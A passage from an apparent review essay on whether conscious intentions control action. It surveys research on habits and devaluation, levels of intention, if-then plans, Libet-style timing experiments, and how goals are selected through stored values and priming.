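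For 30 of the 60 people, there was substantial evidence that the habit's influence changed when it conflicted with their goal, while for seven the evidence favoured a constant influence. Across the whole group, the model that allowed this change had a small advantage. Still, the results suggest that some people can hold back a habit even when they have little more than half a second to respond.

### Brain activity that predicts insensitivity to outcomes

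If habit has its own mechanism, researchers might be able to identify a habit from brain activity instead of inferring it from a failed test. In rats, inactivating the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, makes even overtrained actions sensitive to their outcomes again. The equivalent region in people is the posterior putamen.

In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) scanned 199 people, including 55 psychiatric patients, as they learned to swipe left or right for gold and silver coins. One kind of coin then lost its value. The researchers classified people as goal-directed if at least 64.8% of their swipes were for the coin that had kept its value, and as habitual otherwise.

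The pattern of activity in the left posterior putamen during learning predicted whether a person would later be classed as habitual or goal-directed. In the first 108 people, the prediction was right 63% of the time. The researchers then tested it on people whose data they had not used to develop it. Given one habitual and one goal-directed person, it would correctly identify which was which 67% of the time among healthy people and 74% among patients, compared with 50% by guessing.

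To exclude people who had not understood the devaluation, Johri and colleagues let participants choose freely between the two coins before the main test and left out those who did not clearly prefer the valuable one. This rules out some of the mistakes that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe. But everyone had the same amount of training, so the study cannot show that practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

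Another result makes the label "habitual" doubtful. People who could say afterwards which swipe had earned which coin were more likely to be in the goal-directed group. Someone who had forgotten could not have favoured the valuable coin and might have swiped in both directions equally often. Knowing which swipe went with which cue, which a habit would require, did not predict who would be habitual. Activity in the putamen may therefore predict either who forms habits or who fails to learn what their actions lead to.

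### Sensitivity to goals and awareness

Habit tests measure whether behaviour depends on its outcome, but they rarely measure whether people are aware of what they are doing. Rats can pass the devaluation test although they cannot report a plan, so passing it does not establish conscious control. People who fail it may still be aware of what they are doing, as when a person notices herself pouring a coffee she has sworn off.

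Vaghi and colleagues found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder knew as well as healthy people did how far their actions affected the outcome, but responded more than healthy people when the connection was weak. Molinero and colleagues point out that these extra responses came mainly when the connection was weak but still positive. Responding carried no penalty and still improved the chance of a reward, so it was sensible, even though it looks like a failure of conscious knowledge to control behaviour.

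Wagner and colleagues write that people mostly perform such sequences without being aware of the pattern. So people in their task probably did not know what was pulling them towards a key, although they knew which target they were supposed to choose. Hardwick's participants had learned the new responses before the test and gave them reliably when they had time. Their errors are like the forbidden corrections in the Lyon pointing experiment, where an intention to stop came too late to affect a fast movement.

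In both tasks, a habit interfered with a goal that people still had. This counts against any version of the goals-only view in which automatic processes always serve the current conscious goal, but it does not show that habit can change what a person is trying to achieve. The effect of time is also weaker evidence about consciousness than it may seem, because a process that needs more than half a second may not be conscious.

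## What conscious intentions and plans contribute

Half a second is often too little time to override a habit, but people form many of their intentions days before they act. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister in another city on Saturday. On Saturday she walks to the station and boards a train. Her conscious decision seems to have caused these actions. It is less obvious how a thought she had on Monday can guide her movements on Saturday, or whether it mattered that the thought was conscious.

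### Three levels of intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that a plan fixes an end and leaves many of the means for later. A woman who decides on Monday to take a trip on Saturday does not need to choose a train yet, but she now has a reason to look up trains and to turn down other invitations for Saturday. Her intention sets the goal for her later thinking about means.

Bratman and others distinguished intentions about the future from intentions to act now, and tended to assume that the first kind has no further role once the second has formed. In *The phenomenology of action*, Pacherie (2008) added a third kind and argued that all three help to control an action during its execution.

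The woman forms a distal intention on Monday. It consists of concepts, such as "visit" and "sister", so she can check it against her beliefs and her other plans. A proximal intention ties the plan to her present situation, as when she intends to board this train through this door now. A motor intention represents the immediate goal and the movements that will achieve it, such as how high to lift her foot, in a form the muscles can use.

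Each level deals with different problems. If the step is higher than it looked, the motor intention adjusts her leg, probably before she notices. If a suitcase blocks the door, the proximal intention guides her to another one. If the train is cancelled, she has to return to the distal intention and work out another way to get there. She also weighs side effects at the distal level. If she starts to sneeze and realises she would bring her sister a cold, she may turn back even though the journey is going perfectly.

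Not every action involves all three levels. People make some decisions on the spot, and a routine action can start with only a motor intention. An intention that did not start an action can still help control it later. For example, someone who finds herself at the coffee machine out of habit may notice what she is doing and decide to carry on, and from then on a proximal intention also controls her action.

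Proximal intentions depend on explicit perception and thought, which are slow, so they have less influence when an action has to be fast. Pacherie takes the forbidden corrections in the Lyon pointing experiment as evidence that motor intentions are partly independent of proximal ones.

The philosopher Chiara Brozzo objects that motor intentions are not really intentions, because people cannot become conscious of them or weigh them against their other attitudes. Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept that people have at most partial access to motor intentions (*Intentions*, 2019), but still call these states intentions because they represent goals and bring them about. On this usage, showing that an intention guided a movement does not show that the person consciously controlled the movement.

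### From a concept to a movement

The woman's intention to board the train can combine with her beliefs about timetables because both consist of concepts. Her motor system uses distances, angles and forces instead. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia use the term "interface problem" for the question of how the intention and the motor system work together.

An intention to pick up a cup leaves the details of the movement open. The philosopher Daniel Burnston argues that it only biases the motor system towards a range of suitable movements, and that what the person perceives determines the rest. Attention probably links the intention to the movement. On Wayne Wu's account, the intention directs attention to the cup, and the motor system programs the reach using the information that attention selects.

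This still does not explain how an intention biases the right movements. Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that an intention to "do that" could point to a motor representation, much as a person can say "follow that route" while pointing at a line on a map instead of describing it. But as Mylopoulos and Pacherie object, the person has to know which line to point at, and the proposal does not explain how an intention comes to point to the right motor representation.

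Their own solution relies on learning. A figure-skating fan may know exactly what a triple salchow is, but only someone who can perform the jump has what they call an executable concept of it. Practice links that concept to a motor schema, much like the general plan with open slots described earlier. When the skater decides to jump, the concept activates the schema.

Shepherd proposes that some intentions have both conceptual and motor content. He cites the cursor experiments, in which unconscious recalibration centred on where people had decided to aim. This suggests the motor system had direct access to the decision. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that close coordination between two different kinds of state would produce the same result. Shepherd also allows that repeated practice can link a concept to a motor schema, in which case intentions may not need two kinds of content.

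If the learning account is right and intentions reach the muscles only through links that practice has built, people can directly intend only movements they have learned. A beginner who wants to perform a triple salchow has to intend something simpler, such as bending her knee and swinging her arms. The movements she can intend as a single step therefore change as she learns.

What people know can affect their movements without any decision on their part. McIntosh and Lashley used matchboxes from two familiar British brands, one 25% larger than the other, and made a copy of the larger box at the size of the smaller one. People opened their hands wider to grasp this copy than an ordinary box of the smaller brand. Recognising the brand changed their grip, but presumably none of them had decided to open their hand wider.

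### Revising a plan while acting

Goals often change while people act, though most models of movement start from a fixed goal. Shepherd illustrates this with a swordfight between Peter and Hook. Peter plans to win by baiting Hook into exposing his left side. To do this he has to lunge, duck and adjust his grip, which Shepherd calls the implementational side of control. Peter also has to notice whether the plan is working, fill in its details and change it if Hook does not take the bait. He may even give up on winning and try to escape or protect a bystander. Planning, monitoring and revising make up what Shepherd calls the executive side of control.

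The two sides differ in degree, but brain damage can affect one more than the other. People with ideomotor apraxia have trouble performing movements, while those with ideational apraxia have trouble with the plan, such as understanding what a tool is for.

The swordfight shows that consciousness does more than set a goal and leave the rest to automatic processes. Peter keeps choosing new subgoals while his body carries out the previous one, and he may also replace his main goal. These choices are still goal selection. If he breaks off the fight to save a bystander, he has probably cared about other people's lives all along.

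Executive control need not be conscious. Shepherd argues that unconscious processes contribute to planning and that conscious ones may contribute to movement. His test for conscious control is whether a conscious state makes a critical contribution, so it applies to both planning and movement. To define "critical", he measures control by how closely behaviour matches the content of the intention guiding it, provided the intention causes the behaviour in the right way. We then have to compare control across many similar situations with and without the conscious state.

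For example, suppose Peter's trick works in 70 of 100 similar fights when he consciously watches Hook's left side, and in 40 of 100 when he does not. His conscious attention then contributes a lot to the trick's success. If the trick works 70 times either way, his attention contributes nothing, however vividly he experiences it.

Shepherd admits that researchers can rarely make this comparison. In one study he cites, experienced golfers attempted putts of about 1.5 metres until they missed, which happened after an average of 23 successful putts. During the stroke, they kept their gaze fixed for more than 800 milliseconds on successful putts, compared with 560 on the miss. Their gaze while preparing the putt did not differ reliably. Shepherd suggests that the golfers missed because they lost control of their visual attention, and that this control may be conscious, since golfers feel that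 they are trying to focus. However, whatever spoiled the stroke might also have disturbed their gaze, and the study did not measure awareness.

He also describes a study in which elite high jumpers imagined the jump beforehand. They cleared the bar more often and with better technique when they moved while imagining it than when they stood still. This is evidence against the idea that deliberate preparation always harms experts. But the jumpers used imagery in both conditions, so the improvement may have come from the movement.

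### If-then plans

Researchers can test the effects of planning more directly by randomly assigning some people to make a plan. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal intention, such as "I will swim more often", from an implementation intention, which has the form "if X happens, I will do Y". An example is "if I leave work on time on Monday, I will go straight to the pool".

In an early experiment by Peter Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter, students agreed to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve, due two days later. Some also had to decide when and where they would write it. About three-quarters of these students finished on time, compared with about a third of the others.

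In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 68% of the time. A newer meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covers 642 tests and reports average benefits between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The lower figure corresponds to about 58%. Selective publication could have inflated these averages, as it seems to have done for an external focus of attention, but the research on if-then plans has the advantage that many studies measured what people did in everyday life.

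Gollwitzer argues that an if-then plan works by putting the response under the control of a cue. When the situation arises, the person notices it easily and responds automatically. Conscious planning can thus link a situation to a response in a few moments, when forming that link would otherwise take many repetitions. Like the "prepared reflex" described earlier, the response is automatic only because the person has prepared it.

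The disadvantage of tying an action to a specific cue is that the cue may never occur, or may occur at a bad time. Mylopoulos and Pacherie note that the cue could trigger the action even when unforeseen circumstances make the action a mistake. Someone who leaves the details open can adapt to the situation, but may be unprepared when it arises.

In many of these experiments, both groups had the same goal, but only one had planned how to reach it. The results are some of the best evidence that conscious thought can determine the means people use, as the means-only view claims, and they count against any version of the goals-only view that denies this. They provide no evidence that people can choose their final ends.

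Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Kathleen Vohs reviewed a wider range of such experiments in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?* (2011). They concentrated on studies that randomly assigned people to different mental tasks, such as imagining an event, rehearsing an action or making a plan. They concluded that conscious thoughts do cause behaviour, though usually indirectly, after a delay and together with unconscious processes. Conscious thought seemed especially useful for considering things that are not present, such as future events.

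The experiments show that planning changes behaviour, but they don't show that awareness of the plan matters as well. They compare people who have a plan with people who have none, and asking someone to make a plan gives her both the plan and awareness of it. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare conscious and unconscious versions of the same plan, which is very difficult because participants have to understand the instructions.

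### Goals, strategies and actions in the brain

Brain studies suggest how a plan might connect a goal to a movement. In *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, Koszeghy and Passecker (2026) propose that the brain selects goals, strategies and actions one after another, in three linked loops. Each loop joins part of the frontal cortex to part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain whose outer part seems to matter for habits.

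For example, a rat may have learned that one of two smells leads to food. The first loop, through the ventral striatum, selects the goal of getting food. The second, through the dorsomedial striatum, selects the strategy of following that smell. The third, through the dorsolateral striatum, selects the action of going left, because that is where the smell is today. As with Pacherie's intentions, all three remain active while the rat acts. If the smell moves to the right, only the action has to change.

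The frontal cortex can change what the striatum has selected by switching directly to another option that the animal has already learned, which takes milliseconds or seconds. It can also do so by influencing dopamine release, which changes connections in the striatum over minutes or hours.

Recordings from rats choosing between two holes fit this order. The ventral striatum was most active when a trial began. The dorsomedial striatum most strongly represented the value of each option while the rat was choosing, and the dorsolateral striatum represented the chosen movement just before the rat made it.

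Another report describes two people who received electrical stimulation of the ventral striatum for depression. Within about a minute, one of them said he was planning to see Cologne Cathedral, which he had never visited, and he went the next day. The other said she wanted to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime of hers twelve years earlier. If the stimulation was responsible, it seems to have brought up specific goals, which the patients then became aware of. But these are only two anecdotes, so they could be coincidences.

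Koszeghy and Passecker expect that goals and strategies can become automatic in the same way as movements, though this part of their theory is mostly a prediction. They acknowledge that no experiment has isolated the part of the striatum that they think keeps an animal committed to an option. Much of their evidence comes from rodents and monkeys, which cannot report what they are aware of, so that evidence bears on how goals guide actions, not on whether the goals are conscious.

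### Libet's experiment

In the early 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet tested whether a conscious decision comes early enough to start a movement. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) describes the experiment. Participants watched a clock, flexed a wrist whenever they decided to, and noted when they first felt the urge. On average, they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. But the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that often precedes movement, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain had started preparing the movement about 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of wanting to make it.

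In 2013, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked people to decide spontaneously whether to add or subtract numbers on a screen. Brain activity up to four seconds before the reported decision predicted their choice with 59.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The philosopher Alfred Mele points out that such activity may reflect an early leaning towards one option. People often have a leaning before they decide, and they can still decide against it.

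Mele raises a similar doubt about Libet's conclusion, since the readiness potential may lead to an urge that the person can then accept or reject. Han-Gue Jo and colleagues tested an expert meditator who, after noticing an urge to move, waited as long as possible before acting on it. A similar readiness potential appeared before the urge, but the movement came up to three seconds after it. The result comes from only one person, but it suggests that an urge need not lead directly to a movement.

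In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues questioned whether the readiness potential reflects preparation at all. Brain activity fluctuates randomly, and they proposed that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, they move when the fluctuations happen to cross a threshold. A simplified version of their model has a level of activity, x, that partly decays at each step and receives some random noise:

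x ← 0.9x + noise

The noise is normally distributed and averages zero, and the person moves when x reaches 10. For moments when x is 10, its average value was 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 five steps earlier and 3.5 ten steps earlier. Averaged over many movements, activity therefore seems to build up steadily before a movement, although nothing was preparing it. The build-up appears because researchers line up their recordings by the moment of movement, which leaves out the times when similar activity rose and then fell again.

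On this interpretation, the decision to move happens when activity crosses the threshold, at about the time people report being aware of it. That removes Libet's main reason for thinking that awareness comes too late. But it does not show that awareness causes the movement, since crossing the threshold could produce both.

The timing is also uncertain. Klemm (2010), in *Free will debates*, doubts that people can accurately report when they made a decision, and notes that Libet's participants reported even their movements as starting about 50 milliseconds too early. An error of that size could not explain a 350-millisecond gap, but people may be worse at timing a decision than a movement.

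Libet's experiment examined only the intention to flex a wrist at a particular moment. Participants had already agreed to flex at some point, so they had a conscious distal intention long before the readiness potential began. They had only to choose a moment, and it didn't matter which. Even if unconscious activity determined when they flexed, that would not show that it determined what they were trying to do.

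### Whether decisions are ever conscious

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that no decision is ever conscious, however long it takes. He told Scientific American that people are conscious of mental images and of words in their heads, but never of judgments, decisions, intentions or goals. They know about these only by interpreting the images and words, much as they work out what other people are thinking. When the woman says to herself on Monday, "I'll go on Saturday", she is conscious of the sentence but has to infer that she has decided.

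One of his reasons is that people are often wrong about what goes on in their own minds. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. In *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding* (2013), Shepherd replies that people can be wrong about why they decided and still be conscious of deciding. He imagines a father who gives the last ice cream to his daughter because picturing her joy makes him happy. The father may not realise that he is biased towards her, and may later claim that she deserved it, but he was still aware of deciding to give it to her.

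Carruthers also cites a study in which people heard a click and chose which index finger to move. The researchers sometimes applied a magnetic pulse to the motor areas on one side of the brain. When people moved within 200 milliseconds of the click, they used the hand on the opposite side from the pulse 80% of the time. Carruthers takes this to show that the pulse caused the movement while people believed they had decided. But the pulse had no such effect on slower responses, and the researchers did not report exactly what participants said about deciding. As Shepherd argues, the pulse may have led people to choose a finger they were already close to choosing.

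Carruthers also argues that a real decision has to lead to action without any further reasoning about what to do. In his view, saying "I'll go on Saturday" cannot do this, because it affects the woman's behaviour only if she unconsciously comes to believe that she has decided to go and also wants to do what she has decided. The real decision would then come after the conscious sentence, in a process she is not aware of.

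Shepherd replies that an intention already disposes a person to act, so she doesn't need a further desire to do what she intends. This is convincing for a decision to act immediately, but less so for the woman's plan, because Keith Frankish, whose theory Carruthers draws on, introduces the extra belief and desire precisely to explain how people stick to intentions about the future.

Shepherd's second reply applies even if Carruthers is right about how decisions work. Suppose consciously agreeing to a plan makes it 90% likely that unconscious processes will form the matching intention. The conscious step then largely settles what the person does, and Shepherd thinks we could reasonably call the whole process a conscious decision. The dispute is then partly about the word "decision". The question of control depends more on whether the woman's conscious thoughts on Monday affect what she does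 on Saturday, which they could on either account.

Shepherd claims only that Carruthers has not shown that people never decide consciously, and does not claim to have shown that they sometimes do. For example, unconscious processes might produce both the conscious sentence and the intention, in which case the sentence would predict the action without causing it.

### Control and awareness of control

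Hommel argues that researchers often confuse conscious control with conscious access to control. A speedometer shows the driver how fast the car is going, but covering it does not change the car's speed. Similarly, someone may be aware of controlling her behaviour even though this awareness contributes nothing to the control.

People can feel that they intended an action that someone else caused. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, two people moved a cursor together and stopped it on one of many pictures. One of them was secretly working for the researchers and sometimes forced the stop. The other then rated the stop on a scale from 0 (they had allowed it to happen) to 100 (they had intended it). After forced stops, the average rating was 44 if participants had heard the name of the picture 30 seconds earlier, and 60 if they had heard it 5 seconds earlier. When they were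 free to stop the cursor themselves, the average was 56.

Wegner concluded that the experience of will is an illusion. Shepherd objects that the ratings were never very high, and that an experience can be manipulated without being generally wrong. People experience visual illusions but still see most things accurately. A further objection follows from Hommel's distinction. The ratings measured how much control people thought they had, and conscious plans could still influence behaviour even if such judgments were usually wrong.

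The distinction also weakens some arguments for conscious control. Shepherd relies partly on golfers' experience of trying to focus, but that experience shows they are aware of making an effort, not that the awareness improves their putting.

In *From causation to conscious control* (2023), Lieke Asma argues that Shepherd's account has a different problem: it does not distinguish control from mere causation. In an example from Mylopoulos and Pacherie, John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but when he sees his beloved, emotion makes his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His conscious intention caused the movement he intended, yet he did not control it. Shepherd requires the intention to cause the behaviour in the right way, but Asma argues that he fails to explain what the right way is. Pacherie's answer is that John's fall involved no motor intention.

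Asma prefers an approach based on Anscombe's work, in which an important function of consciousness is to integrate an action into a rational whole. A person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing and how each step serves her purpose. John did not fall to his knees in order to propose, and he had to discover that he was on the floor. But the woman on the train is consciously travelling to see her sister even while she reads a novel, because she knows what the journey is for.

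Experiments could easily miss this contribution because it doesn't necessarily make movements faster or more accurate. It is less clear what would go wrong without it, but the woman might not know when to change her plan. If her sister phones to say she is in hospital in another town, the woman changes trains because she knows she was travelling to see her sister, not to reach a particular station.

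## How goals are selected without deliberation

Before the woman could decide on Monday to visit her sister, the idea of a visit had to occur to her. She did not choose to have that idea, and if another had occurred to her instead, she might have spent Saturday at home. Cushman (2013) gives another example in *The Paradox of Automatic Planning*. Whenever the psychologist sits down to write a paper, he thinks of ice cream, and he soon leaves to get some. He may have to plan how to get it, but he did not arrive at the goal by deliberating.

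Researchers have proposed two ways a person could select a goal without deliberation. The goal may come to mind because pursuing it has brought good results in similar situations, or because something in the surroundings activates it without the person noticing. Either would mean that people do not always consciously choose the goals they pursue, even when they know what those goals are.

### Stored values for goals

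In most laboratory tasks, the experimenter states the goal or offers only a few outcomes. Kool and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, people have far too many possible goals to work out what each would bring. People can plan how to reach a goal only once they have one.

*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposes that people solve this problem by combining the two kinds of control. A person stores a value for each goal in each kind of situation, based on how much reward followed when she pursued it before. She picks a goal with a high stored value and then plans how to reach it. A journalist, for example, has much the same goals every day, such as finding out what has happened, getting interviews and writing a draft. Interviews were worth getting yesterday, so they are probably worth getting today. But interviewing a president takes different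 steps from interviewing a dissident, so the journalist has to plan those steps each time.

In a simplified version, the stored value of a goal, V(g), changes after each attempt in the same way as the stored value of the spoiled coffee did:

V(g) ← V(g) + 0.1(r − V(g))

Here g is the goal the person was pursuing and r is the reward that followed, whether or not she reached g. Next time, she selects the goal with the highest V and takes whichever available action is most likely to achieve it.

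Selecting goals without deliberation is hard to distinguish from ordinary habit or planning, because all three lead people to repeat what has worked. Cushman and Morris therefore adapted the spaceship game. On each trial, participants chose between two of four possible actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 usually led to a red one. Every action had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead.

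Suppose someone chooses action 1, presumably to reach blue, but lands in green and wins. On the next trial, she can choose only between actions 3 and 4. A model-free learner that stores values for actions has learned something about action 1 and nothing about these two. Planning gives no reason to prefer either of them. If p is the chance of reaching the usual state, and B, R and G are the values of blue, red and green, then:

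value of action 3 = pB + (1 − p)G

value of action 4 = pR + (1 − p)G

The difference is p(B − R), which does not contain G. The win shows that green is good, but both actions are equally likely to lead there. Only someone who credits the win to the goal of reaching blue has a new reason to choose action 3. If blue and red both had a stored value of 5 and the win was worth 10, blue's value would now be 5.5.

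In several experiments, people became more likely to choose the other action that led to blue. This is good evidence that they were not deliberating, because blue had not produced the reward and anyone who thought it through would have seen that. The rule leads to mistakes in a game designed to reveal it, but it works well when reaching a goal usually brings the reward.

The experiments provide less evidence about awareness. Cushman and Morris inferred participants' goals from their choices, and the participants may have known that they were aiming for blue. They probably did not know why blue had come to seem the better target. That would fit Hommel's observation that people are commonly aware of their goal but cannot say why they ended up with it.

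Morris (2022) reports in *Habits of thought* that people keep setting a goal that has brought them reward even when they know the reward is irrelevant to their present situation. In contrast, people used only planning to choose sequences of key presses they had learned to treat as a unit, which agrees with Dezfouli and Balleine's proposal that a goal-directed process selects such sequences.

### Which options come to mind

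The journalist chooses among a handful of familiar goals, but someone deciding what to cook could make thousands of dishes and will think of perhaps three. Morris, Phillips and colleagues argue in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that an option's stored value, meaning how good it has generally been in the past, determines whether it comes to mind. The person then works out which of those few options is best now.

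A simulation shows why it would be useful to evaluate only a few options suggested by stored values. A person might have 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time, and need 1 unit to evaluate an action and 25 to perform it. If she evaluates everything, she finds the best action but can perform it only once. If she always takes the first option her stored values suggest, she can act 41 times, but often badly. If she evaluates five suggestions each time, deciding and acting take 30 units, so she can act 34 times. When stored values were an imperfect guide to current ones, the simulated agents earned most by considering between 2 and 12 options. Evaluating everything came closer to being worthwhile when there were only about 20 options and acting took a long time.

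To test whether people do this, Morris and colleagues needed situations in which the usual favourites were poor choices. They asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. People had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every dish they had thought of, including any they had rejected immediately, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the situation.

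Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% were ones people liked more than average and 13% were ones they liked less. Only 49% were better than average for someone recovering from surgery, and 33% were worse. But 85% of the final choices suited the situation better than average. How much people generally liked a dish seemed to affect whether they thought of it, but not whether they chose it once they had.

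In another version of the experiment, people also rated how often they ate each dish. Liking predicted which dishes came to mind about three times as strongly as frequency did, which makes it less likely that people thought of dishes they liked simply because they cook them often. In Wagner's key-pressing task, by contrast, repetition best explained the strength of a habit. People may also like most of the dishes they know, in which case liked dishes would dominate any list.

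Morris and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning the values themselves. They made each month of the year worth between 1 and 12 points, in an order that differed from person to person, and people learned these values by choosing between pairs of months 132 times. In a new task with new rewards, people then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The best answer is May. The researchers emphasised that the earlier points had nothing to do with this task.

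Months that had earned more points still came to mind more often. The effect was small. In the first of these experiments, the odds of thinking of a month were about 1.4 times as high for the 12-point month as for the 1-point month. If 30% of people thought of the 1-point month, about 38% would think of the 12-point one. After a month came to mind, its old point value had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

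The worst months also came to mind slightly more often than middling ones, which suggests that extremes are memorable whether they are good or bad. Morris and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,787 people, half of whom learned about months that lost points instead of earning them. People in that half did not think mostly of the months with the biggest losses, as they should have if memorability explained everything, but they did not favour the months with the smallest losses either. Stored value may therefore bring options to mind only when people have learned it from gains, or its effect and that of memorability may have cancelled out.

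Conscious thought has an important but limited role in these results. The people who imagined having sore gums usually rejected unsuitable dishes, so past reward did not dictate their choices. But a person cannot choose a dish that never occurs to her, and stored values influence which dishes do. She has some control over this because she can keep trying to think of others, and people reported considering more options when they had more time.

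### Planning that stops early

Stored values can also enter a plan at its far end. A chess player may look three moves ahead and then judge the resulting position by whether such positions have usually gone well. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this strategy "plan-until-habit". The person works out the first k steps and uses a stored value for everything after that:

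value = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × stored value

Each r is the reward expected at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose someone plans two steps ahead (k = 2), expects rewards of 0 and then 2, and would end up in a situation with a stored value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.9. She would be acting on stored value alone if k were zero, and planning everything if k were large enough to cover the whole future.

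Earlier tasks were too short to detect a strategy in between, so Keramati and colleagues added a step. Participants made two choices in a row, each of which led to its usual destination 70% of the time, and ended in one of four final states. Only one of the four held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials before moving. What people should do after a win depends on how far ahead they plan:

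| Steps on the winning trial | Full planning | One step, then stored value | Stored value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat first choice | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual, unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups' first choices fitted a mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit, with no use of stored values alone. The group with less time relied more on plan-until-habit. The samples were small, but people who stopped planning early at the first choice also tended to use stored values at the second, as we would expect if some people generally plan less than others.

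When planning stops early, the point where it stops becomes a goal. A participant who looks one step ahead tries to reach the middle state because reaching it has been good in the past. She plans how to get there without working out what she would do next, so she has not examined whether the goal is worth pursuing.

Keramati and colleagues note that the Cushman and Morris model cannot explain their results. If people in their task had aimed for the same state again, they would have repeated their first choice after every win, as in the last column of the table, but they did not. This shows that habitual goal selection was not the only process involved in this task, but it does not undermine the evidence from the game with the green state. Kool and colleagues say it is still unclear whether people use these strategies together or switch between them.

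In an experiment by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, participants relied more on planning in rounds where the rewards were five times as large, but only in a version of the game in which planning earned more. Kool and colleagues predict that higher stakes would also make people rely less on habitual goals. They add that a person cannot deliberate at length about whether to deliberate, because that would use up the effort she was trying to save. They therefore suggest that stored values govern this choice too, which would mean that even careful thought about a goal begins with a step the person has not thought about.

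Planning can in turn influence stored values. In an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto, people learned that one of two first moves was better, and later learned separately that the other move led to a better place. When they returned to the first choice, they shifted towards the other move, although the researchers had told them that only the first move would now count. Ordinary planning would have ignored the later places, and simple model-free learning could not have connected them to the first move. Kool and colleagues favour the explanation that people had mentally replayed the moves and updated their stored values from the replay.

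Three results support this. A distracting task during the later learning reduced the shift, a short rest before the final choice increased it, and distraction during the final choice made no difference. The experiment suggests that what a person imagines could affect which goals attract her later, without her deliberating again, though it did not show that the replay was conscious.

### Goals that outlast their reward

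If goals can become habitual, they should persist when the reward stops, and people should find it harder to switch to other goals. *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024) tested both predictions with 86 people. Participants saw a field of moving shapes, and a symbol indicated whether to judge their main colour, shape or direction. Correct answers earned money 85% of the time under one of these three rules and 15% under the other two. After a six-minute break, participants continued with no chance of reward.

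Participants were still slightly faster and more accurate with the rule that had been well rewarded. Someone who would otherwise answer 74% of trials correctly would answer about 77% correctly with that rule. But participants were no worse at switching to the other rules, so their use of the rewarded rule lacked the inflexibility that usually defines a habit. The experiment shows that past reward can help people carry out a goal, but it provides little evidence about whether reward leads them to choose one, because a symbol told participants which rule to use on every trial.

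In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues came closer to finding the inflexibility that Ballard and colleagues were looking for. People chose between two keys, each of which could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. On some trials, gold earned a point and black had no effect on the score, while on others, black lost a point and gold had no effect. On-screen instructions told people which rule applied.

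When the goal was to get gold, people still tended to avoid keys that had produced black circles. The evidence for the opposite error, seeking gold when only black mattered, was weaker. A model in which the old goal persisted fitted participants' choices better than one in which they sometimes forgot the instruction. The error may have been worthwhile because switching goals takes effort, and in simulations, someone who ignored the instructions to switch scored only a little below someone who followed them perfectly.

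### Goals activated by unnoticed cues

Under the other proposal, a person can come to pursue a goal even if it has not been rewarding in the same situation before. In priming, exposure to one thing, such as a word or picture, affects how a person later responds to something else. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues argued that priming can activate a goal, which the person then pursues without being aware of it.

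In one experiment, students looked for words hidden in a grid of letters. For some of them, the list included words about achievement, such as "win", "succeed" and "strive". These students found more words than the others in later puzzles that had nothing to do with achievement. In another experiment, a voice on an intercom told students to stop working. Of those who had seen the achievement words, 57% carried on, compared with 22% of the others. The students could see the words, but they supposedly did not notice that the words had affected them.

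Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts later proposed that a cue brings an outcome to mind, and that a person is motivated to pursue the outcome if she associates it with something pleasant. In a 2008 experiment, they and Hans Marien flashed words about physical effort too briefly for participants to see, then asked the participants to squeeze a handgrip. Those who had been exposed to the effort words started squeezing sooner. When pleasant words had accompanied the effort words, participants also squeezed harder.

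A faster start need not involve a goal, since a word about effort might just prepare the hand to squeeze. The tests for habits suggest how to tell a primed goal from a primed response. If a cue has activated a goal, the cue's effect should depend on how much the person currently wants the outcome. She should also look for another means if the usual one fails, and lose interest once she has succeeded. None of this should happen if the cue has only primed a response. The students in Bargh's study persisted despite an obstacle, which looks more like pursuing a goal. In a study by Erin Strahan and colleagues, hidden words about thirst made people drink more only if they were already thirsty, so the words seem to have strengthened an existing want.

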